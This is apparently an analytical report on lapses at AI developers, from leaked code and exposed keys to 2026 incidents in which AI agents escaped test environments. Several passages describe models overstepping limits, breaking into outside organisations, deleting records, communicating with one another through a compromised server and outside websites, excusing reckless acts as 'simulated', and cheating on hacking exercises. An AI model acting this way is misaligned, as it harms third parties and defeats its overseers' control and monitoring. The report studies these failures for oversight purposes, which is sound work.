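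An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in February 2025. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code source code leaked through npm registry misconfiguration* cites a community analysis that traced the earlier leak to the same kind of debugging file. Anthropic withdrew that version, but any other changes it made did not prevent a similar leak 13 months later.

Other developers made comparable mistakes. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz reported in *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database* that an intruder could have taken full control of the database.

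At xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, an employee posted an access key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) that a security firm warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. In July, Krebs reported that a US government employee had posted another xAI key, which also kept working after the file containing it disappeared. xAI was slow to cancel the leaked key both times, although the second leak was not its own mistake.

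Two developers let search engines find users' conversations. OpenAI removed an option that made shared ChatGPT conversations searchable, after its head of security said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. A few weeks later, Forbes found more than 370,000 Grok conversations in search results. At Meta, a bug let users see other people's prompts by changing a number in a request, according to TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (2025). Meta said it had found no sign of abuse.

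| Lapse | What failed | What outsiders could get | Protection affected | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, until January 2025 | A server did not check who was asking | Other users' prompts and the AI's answers | User privacy | Fixed the fault and paid its finder $10,000 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database had no password | Over a million log entries, including chats and secret keys | Control of access to company systems | Closed the database after Wiz's warning |
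| Anthropic, February 2025 | A release included the original code | Code for an early Claude Code, and how it connected to internal systems | Secrecy of the tool's guardrails | Withdrew the release |
| xAI, March–April 2025 | An employee posted a key, and xAI left it active | Use of unreleased models | Control over who can use the models | The key came off GitHub after a second warning |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | An option let search engines list chats | Users' conversations | User privacy | Removed the option |
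| Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Files were public by default | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | None known | Restricted access |
| Anthropic, 31 March 2026 | A release pointed to an open archive | About 500,000 lines of code | Secrecy of the tool's guardrails | Promised measures against a repeat |

The DeepSeek and xAI mistakes came closer to a serious failure than the Anthropic leaks did. A stolen key to DeepSeek's systems might have opened others, and the xAI key let strangers use models that the company had not released. Neither is the same as stealing a model's weights. (DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models anyway, so an attacker would gain little by stealing them.)

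### The argument over the March 2026 leaks

Critics saw a pattern in Anthropic's mistakes. *Anthropic is having a month*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, contrasts the company's reputation as "the careful AI company" with its two slips in a week. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) counts a third slip.

In the third incident, Anthropic filed a copyright complaint asking GitHub to remove copies of the leaked code, and GitHub took down about 8,100 projects, many of them legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Ars Technica reports that Anthropic listed nearly 100 copies in the complaint but also alleged that most or all of the others infringed copyright to the same extent. Anthropic then limited its request to the 96 it had listed. Its staff called the wider removals unintentional and blamed "a communication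 mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. The error annoyed developers but did not affect the safety of any model.

Anthropic saw the code leak as an isolated mistake and told Nolan it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

The timing is weak evidence for the critics. If a company has four lapses at random times in a year, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least two fall within five days of each other. Among six such companies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has a cluster like that. Journalists also look harder at a company that has just had a leak, so they are more likely to notice the next one.

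Apple has made the same mistake as Anthropic. In late 2025, it released a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code. This happened even though, according to Roy Paz of LayerX, large companies usually have several checks against such mistakes. A single leak may therefore be weak evidence about Anthropic.

The repetition is better evidence, because Anthropic had a warning in February 2025 and could have added an automatic check for debugging files. Its denial that anyone bypassed the normal safeguards is a weak defense. If staff followed the normal process, that process failed to catch an error that had already happened once.

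Shazhaev claims more broadly that AI companies' abilities are growing faster than the "operational foundation" beneath them. He recommends requiring several sign-offs before each release and protecting a tool's code with the same access controls as model weights. He says the leak spread because Anthropic had none of these protections, but he offers no inside knowledge of its systems and is promoting his own infrastructure concept. A company also has good reason to guard its weights more closely than the code of a program it sends to customers, so the leak of that code is poor evidence that the weights are badly protected.

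Two of Shazhaev's other examples happened outside Anthropic. In the same week, attackers took over an account behind a widely used software package, and an attack on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, exposed training data from several major AI developers. These examples support his point about the industry, but they weaken the case that Anthropic was unusually careless.

### Intruders, suppliers and an arrest

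In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme for outsiders who look for security flaws. The agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies and reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and messages about advanced models. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), relays the Washington Post's account.

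Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained access to a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contact details and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or model weights. It closed the route they had used, informed federal officials, and turned off the affected software until the suppliers had fixed it.

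Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the break-in was. Cathedral presented it as a warning about America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral responded that it had kept its access to data to a minimum (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

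Both sides have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and investors value it at $1.4 billion (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request. He concluded that the researchers had found a major problem, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better even though every company finds this difficult.

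Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. This is consistent with the 12-hour figure if Cathedral started counting when its agents turned to the suppliers' software. The failed attempt is slightly reassuring about Anthropic's own defences, but a government could try for much longer than a few days. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest.

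Google and OpenAI had similar trouble with suppliers. In *The Cost of a Call* (2025), Google disclosed that criminals had copied contact details and notes about small businesses from one of its customer databases, which ran on Salesforce software. Google cut off their access and said most of the information was already public. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the stolen data, but no conversations or passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its suppliers.

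None of these three intrusions is known to have weakened a protection against a serious safety failure, but another problem at a supplier may have. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Within days, there were reports that an unauthorised group was using it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

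If the report was right, this was the most worrying access error of the period, because the group had got around the limited release, one of the main safeguards against misuse of the model. Using a model through a supplier is still much less dangerous than having its weights, because the developer can cut off a user but can't take back copied weights.

The OpenAI case of October 2026 involves an alleged crime rather than a mistake. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device in a San Francisco conference room around 30 September. Officials accuse an engineer at the company of trying to record sensitive conversations about its technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that the engineer pleaded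 not guilty.

According to OpenAI's account, summarised in *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* (Baig, 2026), the company used its own AI models to trace the device and concluded that an employee had planted it days earlier. OpenAI says it went to the FBI, dismissed the employee and saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the case shows that a trusted employee could get a recorder into a room where executives discussed secrets. Any company with thousands of employees may hire somebody who betrays it, so finding the device within days reflects well on OpenAI, though nobody knows how many devices companies have failed to find.

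### Mistakes in the safety work

Errors in testing, training and supervising models matter more than misplaced files, because those activities are supposed to prevent serious failures.

**Late and missing reports.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a safety report three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

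xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The framework and the report both appeared on 20 August.

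A late report prevents outsiders from finding a flaw in the developer's tests before millions of people start using the model, although it does not make the model more dangerous if the developer did the tests on time. A company can miss a deadline only if it has set one. DeepSeek, for example, had not signed the international commitments that led xAI and others to publish frameworks, so nobody could accuse it of being late.

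**Unapproved changes to Grok.** In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who made the change without asking. On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process to make an "unauthorized modification". It promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

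In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update that activated old code for 16 hours and made Grok imitate users' extremist posts. This fault was different from the one in May, but a team monitoring Grok around the clock should have noticed it much sooner.

The weak review process matters more for safety than the political content of these answers, which attracted most of the attention. The same weakness could let an employee remove a model's safeguards or make it serve someone's private aims.

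**A flattering ChatGPT.** On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the existing signal that had limited flattery.

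Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because it had no test for flattery, its other measurements looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. NASA made a similar choice before the Challenger launch. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence was qualitative.

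**Training errors.** Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 discloses that testing found early versions of the model too willing to follow dangerous instructions, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this, and largely corrected the problem before release.

Redwood Research criticised an error in which the code that scored a model's work had access to the model's written reasoning. This error is harder to correct, because tests that rely on that reasoning might not reveal any damage.

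**Faults after release.** Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Willison, in *Anthropic*, praised the company for publishing so much detail and quoted its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. According to Anthropic's post-mortem, one bug affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and the company's tests missed the decline users were reporting. The bugs did not make Claude dangerous, but similar tests might also miss a gradual loss of its safeguards.

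| Lapse | What failed | Protection affected | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March–April 2025 | Safety report came three weeks after release | Outside checks on testing | Published the report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No system card for GPT-4.1 | Outside checks on testing | Said none was necessary |
| xAI, May–August 2025 | Framework and Grok 4 report were late | Published safety rules and outside checks | Published both in August |
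| xAI, February and May 2025 | Employees changed Grok's instructions without approval | Review of changes to a live model | Promised tighter review and constant monitoring |
| xAI, July 2025 | An update activated old code | Testing and monitoring of updates | Removed the old code |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A training change encouraged flattery, and no test measured it | Testing before release | Withdrew the update and promised new tests |
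| Anthropic, before May 2025 | Training left out a set of safety examples | Training against misuse | Largely corrected it before release |
| Anthropic, disclosed in 2026 | Scoring code could see the model's reasoning | Monitoring of that reasoning | Disclosed the error |
| Anthropic, August–September 2025 | Three bugs made answers worse | Monitoring of live models | Fixed the bugs and promised more sensitive tests |

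### Why the companies' records are hard to compare

Anthropic appears in these records more often than any other developer, partly because it disclosed its own training errors. Its reputation for care also makes its mistakes more newsworthy than Apple's.

Security researchers also inspect some developers more closely than others. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database because it decided to look at the company the week DeepSeek's chatbot became famous. A less popular developer could leave a database open for a year without anyone reporting it.

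Among mistakes that outsiders could discover for themselves, Anthropic had three leaks of code and files, and DeepSeek had one exposed database. If two equally careful companies with equal exposure had four such mistakes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 62.5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's database exposed users' conversations and secret keys, which none of Anthropic's leaks did.

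## The 2026 agent breaches and what preceded them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond the limits of hacking tests and broke into outside organisations' computers. The known harm was limited, but these were serious safety failures because containment had failed and the models were acting beyond their developers' control. Researchers can now check whether smaller problems had given any warning of them.

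### The breaches

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in a sealed-off environment and turned off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI, the agents tried to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. Once they reached the internet, they guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. They ran code on its servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

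Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring detected the attack, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations:

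- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
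- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its target's records. It also disclosed a fourth case that it had missed in its first search, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

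Early in August OpenAI and Meta disclosed break-ins similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test conducted by an outside company, with no known effect beyond that site's own data. The next day Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioning Meta's safeguards. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relays a report that the model also altered the organisation's internal systems.

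In a test that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, let agents use the internet to download tools but didn't tell them what else they could or could not do there. It later identified 19 actions that went beyond the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of the others came from Claude Mythos 5, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

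Clearer instructions might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic reran parts of the model's earlier attack, which used a malicious software package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after these incidents. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, and on 18 August it announced stronger controls. But on 20 September an agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models again.

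By then OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in Australia and the United States. Some of its agents had posted ChatGPT users' private images online. The incidents involving US government sites seem to have been milder. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information.

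The September escape did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it reflects worse on OpenAI's controls because the company had just strengthened them. The agent found a different gap this time, and OpenAI was probably more likely to notice a small escape after July. Still, the same kind of safeguard failed again within five weeks of the announcement.

### One supplier, three developers

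The summer's breaches had fewer separate causes than the number of disclosures suggests.

| Who ran the test environment | Whose models went beyond it | Why they could reach the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | The models exploited flaws in supporting software |
| Irregular, a security testing company | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
| UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic and OpenAI | The testers allowed it on purpose |

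All four of Anthropic's cases, Meta's case and the attack on the website by OpenAI's model happened in tests that Irregular had built. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains the best-known fault. Irregular's engineers invented a company as the target of an exercise and checked whether the name was in use, but missed a little-known website that used it. Because the test machines could reach the internet, models from several developers attacked the real site.

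Irregular's explanation is too narrow. It traces the problem to this one scenario and treats the later disclosures as the same issue, but Anthropic's first three cases came from three different scenarios, and the coincidence of names explains only one of them. All three had an open internet connection. The two companies explain that connection differently. Irregular writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, while Anthropic attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between them.

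After the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's disclosure a week later added little evidence about how often developers make such mistakes on their own, because it involved the same supplier as Anthropic's cases.

A shared supplier makes simultaneous breaches at several developers much more likely, just as a shared fault can disable all the pumps at a nuclear plant. Suppose three developers each have a 5 per cent chance a year of a breach through their own mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, the chance that all three have a breach in the same year is 1 in 8,000. If they also share a supplier with a 2 per cent chance a year of making an error that causes a breach at all three, that chance rises to at least 1 in 50.

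This fault was in Irregular's test environment, so nobody could have found it by counting the leaked files at Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Irregular's own record would have been more relevant than that of any of its customers.

The customers still had chances to catch the error. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read more of the records afterwards. Time may have been short, since Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. All three developers missed the open connection, so the episode is evidence of a weakness they shared, not that one was more careless than another. The episode also supports the prevention claim for this mistake, because Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

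### Leaks compared with earlier containment problems

The source code leaks of March 2026 were a poor warning of these breaches. Claude had already broken into outside systems in January, although nobody knew until August. The most serious breach happened at OpenAI, but Anthropic had more known leaks of code and files. xAI had left keys exposed in 2025, and DeepSeek a database, but neither disclosed a breach in the summer of 2026, when three other developers did. They may just have run fewer tests of this kind or not searched their records.

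Anthropic's leaks and Irregular's misconfigured tests both involved a wrong setting that nobody checked, and someone could cite this as evidence of a common culture of carelessness. But the errors happened at different companies, and Meta and OpenAI had the same problem with the same supplier. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit that description well, because the agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about.

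Earlier containment problems resemble the breaches much more closely. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a hacking exercise in which the target was not working. The model found a misconfigured part of the surrounding test system and used it to get the answer, behaviour that OpenAI considered benign. More recently, Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. IT Brief New Zealand describes an internal OpenAI model that kept probing its surroundings after meeting restrictions, whereas earlier systems tended to stop. OpenAI halted access to the model and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before using the model again.

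These problems and the breaches share a cause. A persistent model with no permitted way to finish its task looks for another way. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model. These were 22 per cent of all the exercises but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with each other while getting out of the test environment. At Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to the internet after they struggled to reach their intended targets. The earlier problems also involved the same safeguard as the breaches, the limits around the model's working environment, so they meet both conditions for a plausible predictor.

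Meeting those conditions does not make them a good forecast. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. After the breaches, it searched its training records for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away a rule or fact that blocks its goal. Mythos 5 had reasoned this way when it concluded that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic also built tests in which a model might try to get past the limits of its environment.

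| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Reckless acts excused as "simulated", in certain computer tasks | Test runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.09% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.02% | 0% |

The two training columns cover late training. Mild biased reasoning was least common in Mythos 5, the model whose breach worries Anthropic most. A narrower kind of event, closer to what Mythos 5 did in the breach, is not a much better predictor, because Opus 5 had the highest rate but made far fewer escape attempts than Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that the models trained on different mixtures of tasks, so their rates are hard to compare. Early in its training, Mythos 5 had excused reckless acts as simulated in 0.65 per cent of these tasks. That rate might have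 stood out, but Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely at the time.

The escape tests look more promising. Anthropic ran them on eight models, and the three that had been involved in breaches had the second, third and fourth highest escape rates. (The January breach involved an early version of Opus 4.6, not the released one.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70 per cent, but no known breach. Even if escape rates were unrelated to breaches, the three models would rank at least this high about one time in eight. Anthropic designed the tests after the breaches, to reproduce the same kind of behaviour, and the newest models may never have had an open connection to misuse. Identifying a risky model before a breach would be better evidence that the tests can predict one.

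### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI had more specific warnings than anything in a system card. Its own account of the Hugging Face attack lists several:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal file server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw signs of both.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the server to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
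- On 5 July, after the server had broken down, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, blocked the routes they knew about, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet again.

Earlier in the year, other agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with roughly 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) writes that the episode closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that agents also communicated through more than ten other websites without permission, although they did not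 hack them. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

Investigators compiled this list after they knew the outcome. OpenAI says only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge the alert of 27 June, we would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by a breach. Hacking tests produce many alerts because the agents are meant to behave like attackers. Irregular points out that existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in such a test. If one alert in 500 came from agents that were about to break out, staff could let the test continue after 499 of those alerts without a breach. Stopping the test every time might still be the better choice if it caused little disruption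 and a breach would cause serious harm.

The discovery of 5 July is different because it was important regardless of what happened later. The agents had taken over a server that OpenAI used to let them fetch software without internet access. Repairing the known faults and restarting within two days made sense only if the agents were unlikely to find new ones, and they had just found one that the server's maker did not know about. OpenAI also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time. As with the Davis-Besse memos, some people in the organisation had seen the danger, but it was not understood by those who could have acted on it.

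Before July 2026, the public could read about leaked source code in detail, but only people inside OpenAI knew of the warnings: the agents' notes, the alert and the compromised server. The lapses that got the most attention were therefore among the least relevant to the breaches.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September the number of known incidents seemed to rise sharply. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The cases included getting around restrictions, setting up message boards and escaping from test environments. Some attempts had failed, some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

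A total like this means little without the number of runs it came from. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Thirty thousand incidents would be one in ten of 300,000 runs, but about one in 16,000 of the 481 million records that Anthropic searched. The definition of an incident matters just as much, since Anthropic looked only for cases as bad as the break-ins.

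The same article cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. The figure comes from adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. Most test runs don't put the model in that position, so the rate doesn't apply to them. The rate also counts attempts rather than successful escapes. In 10,000 adversarial runs, Anthropic should expect about 150 attempts. If one attempt in a hundred got past the remaining safeguards, there would be one or two real escapes.

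That is still a reason for concern, since even a tiny risk per run adds up. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer would have these chances of at least one break-in:

| Runs | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

The real risk was less evenly spread, because four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. But the table shows why a small developer with no break-ins may be no safer than a large one with several. It also shows that a developer can make its models ten times less likely to misbehave and still have as many incidents if it runs ten times as many tests.

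Part of the large count may also come from a more thorough search, since OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. A company could most easily reduce its total by stopping adversarial tests.

### How much so few breaches can show

The breaches that became public in July and August 2026 involved three developers and, counted by test environment, about three separate causes. That is far too few to measure whether lapses predict breaches. If three out of six developers had a breach, even a perfect match, in which those three also had the most lapses, would occur by chance one time in 20.

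The cluster of reports in the summer also doesn't show that breaches suddenly became more common in July, because it was partly a result of companies looking at the same time. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found break-ins dating back to April, and later found others dating back to January.

Investigators with access to internal records could learn more than outsiders can from the breaches alone. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to test records from outside the period of the incidents. Those records could show how often the same behaviour had no consequences. Similar access to OpenAI's security alerts would help investigators establish whether the 27 June alert was unusual.

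The European Commission could ask for such records too, because the AI Act lets it request information from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models.

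## What an outsider can infer about an AI developer

Most people learn about a mistake at an AI developer from a news story or a company statement. Neither usually includes the internal records that would show how close the mistake came to a disaster. An outsider can still get a rough idea of what the mistake reveals by asking five questions:

- Which safeguard did the mistake weaken or get past? It might be a password, a check on new releases, scrutiny by outside experts or the limits around a test.
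- Would a serious failure have to get past the same safeguard? If not, the mistake is probably a poor predictor.
- How much activity lay behind it? One escape in 100 test runs is far more worrying than one in 100,000.
- How did it come to light? A developer that searches its own records will find mistakes that a less careful one misses.
- What changed afterwards? The company may have worked out why its checks failed, or it may have apologised and carried on.

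### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's containment is weak. In any year, 60 per cent of developers with weak containment leak source code, compared with 40 per cent of those with sound containment. A model escapes a test environment at 50 per cent of developers with weak containment and 5 per cent of those with sound containment.

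Among 1,000 such developers, 100 would have weak containment and 900 would have sound containment.

| What happened in the year | Weak developers | Sound developers | Chance that containment is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code leak | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| No leak | 40 | 540 | 7% |
| Containment failure | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| No containment failure | 50 | 855 | 6% |

After a leak, the chance of weak containment is 60 out of 420, or about 14 per cent. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A leak is 1.5 times as likely at a developer with weak containment (60 per cent, against 40 per cent at other developers), so the odds of weak containment rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9.

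A containment failure is 10 times as likely at a developer with weak containment as at one with sound containment. Such a failure raises the estimated probability that a developer's containment is weak from 10 to about 53 per cent, so nearly half of the developers that have one still have sound containment. A year without a leak lowers the estimate only from 10 to 7 per cent, because many developers with weak containment get through a year without one.

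A disaster is unlikely even at a developer with weak containment. Suppose the yearly chance of a failure that does grave harm is 5 per cent at weak developers and 1 per cent at sound ones. An outsider would then estimate the average risk at 1.4 per cent before any news. News of a leak would raise that estimate to about 1.6 per cent, and news of a containment failure would raise it to about 3.1 per cent.

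### Changing the assumptions

| Changed assumption | Chance of weak containment after a leak | After a containment failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 53% |
| Starting chance of 2% | 3% | 17% |
| Starting chance of 30% | 39% | 81% |
| Leaks equally common at weak and sound developers | 10% | 53% |
| Ten times as many tests | 14% | 22% |
| Sound developers disclose more of their failures | 14% | 22% |

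Two people who agree about how informative a containment failure is can still reach very different conclusions if they started with different opinions of the company. Someone who thought weak containment very unlikely should put its probability at only 17 per cent after a failure.

If developers run ten times as many tests, each with the same risk, the chance of at least one failure in a year rises from 5 to 40 per cent at a sound developer and from 50 to 99.9 per cent at a weak one. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2.5, so a failure is weaker evidence of weak containment. But a year without any failure would almost rule out weak containment if failures reliably came to light. That is a strong assumption, since nobody knew about Claude's January 2026 break-in until August.

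For the last row of the table, suppose that weak developers find and disclose 20 per cent of their containment failures, while sound ones disclose 80 per cent. Each year, the public would then hear about a failure at 10 per cent of weak developers and 4 per cent of sound ones, which also gives a ratio of 2.5. This correction doesn't apply when the victim discovers and announces the attack.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can also give a badly wrong estimate when several mistakes have the same cause. Suppose a developer's release process has no check for stray files, and the developer leaks code twice before anyone adds one. Someone who treated the leaks as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 twice and get 20 per cent. But without the check, a second leak may be as likely at a developer with sound containment as at one with weak containment. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so the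 estimate stays at 14 per cent. Counting five leaks from that process separately would give 46 per cent, nearly as high as the estimate after a containment failure.

### A leak, a late report and a breach

Anthropic's checks on software releases failed to stop the Claude Code leak of March 2026, which exposed an archive that should have required a login. No public evidence shows that the model's weights or the test environments depended on those checks. Outsiders could find the leaked code themselves, so unusual openness by Anthropic does not explain why people heard about it. To judge how often the checks fail, an outsider would also need to know how many releases Anthropic made without a leak.

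An outsider can conclude at most that Anthropic had no reliable check for debugging files in Claude Code releases, even 13 months after a similar leak. In the worked example, a leak adds only about four percentage points to the chance of weak containment, so it would take much more evidence to justify the common conclusion that a company that leaks its code can't be trusted with dangerous models.

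xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, so outsiders could not scrutinize its tests. That scrutiny could help prevent a serious failure if xAI's testers had missed a dangerous ability. xAI had also missed its own deadline for a revised safety framework. An outsider could reasonably conclude that xAI's promises about publication were unreliable, and that people used Grok 4 for weeks before independent experts could check the company's tests. But the delay does not show that xAI had not tested the model.

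An outsider who checks only whether a developer has published a report may miss problems with the evidence in it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in a survey of how staff used the model.

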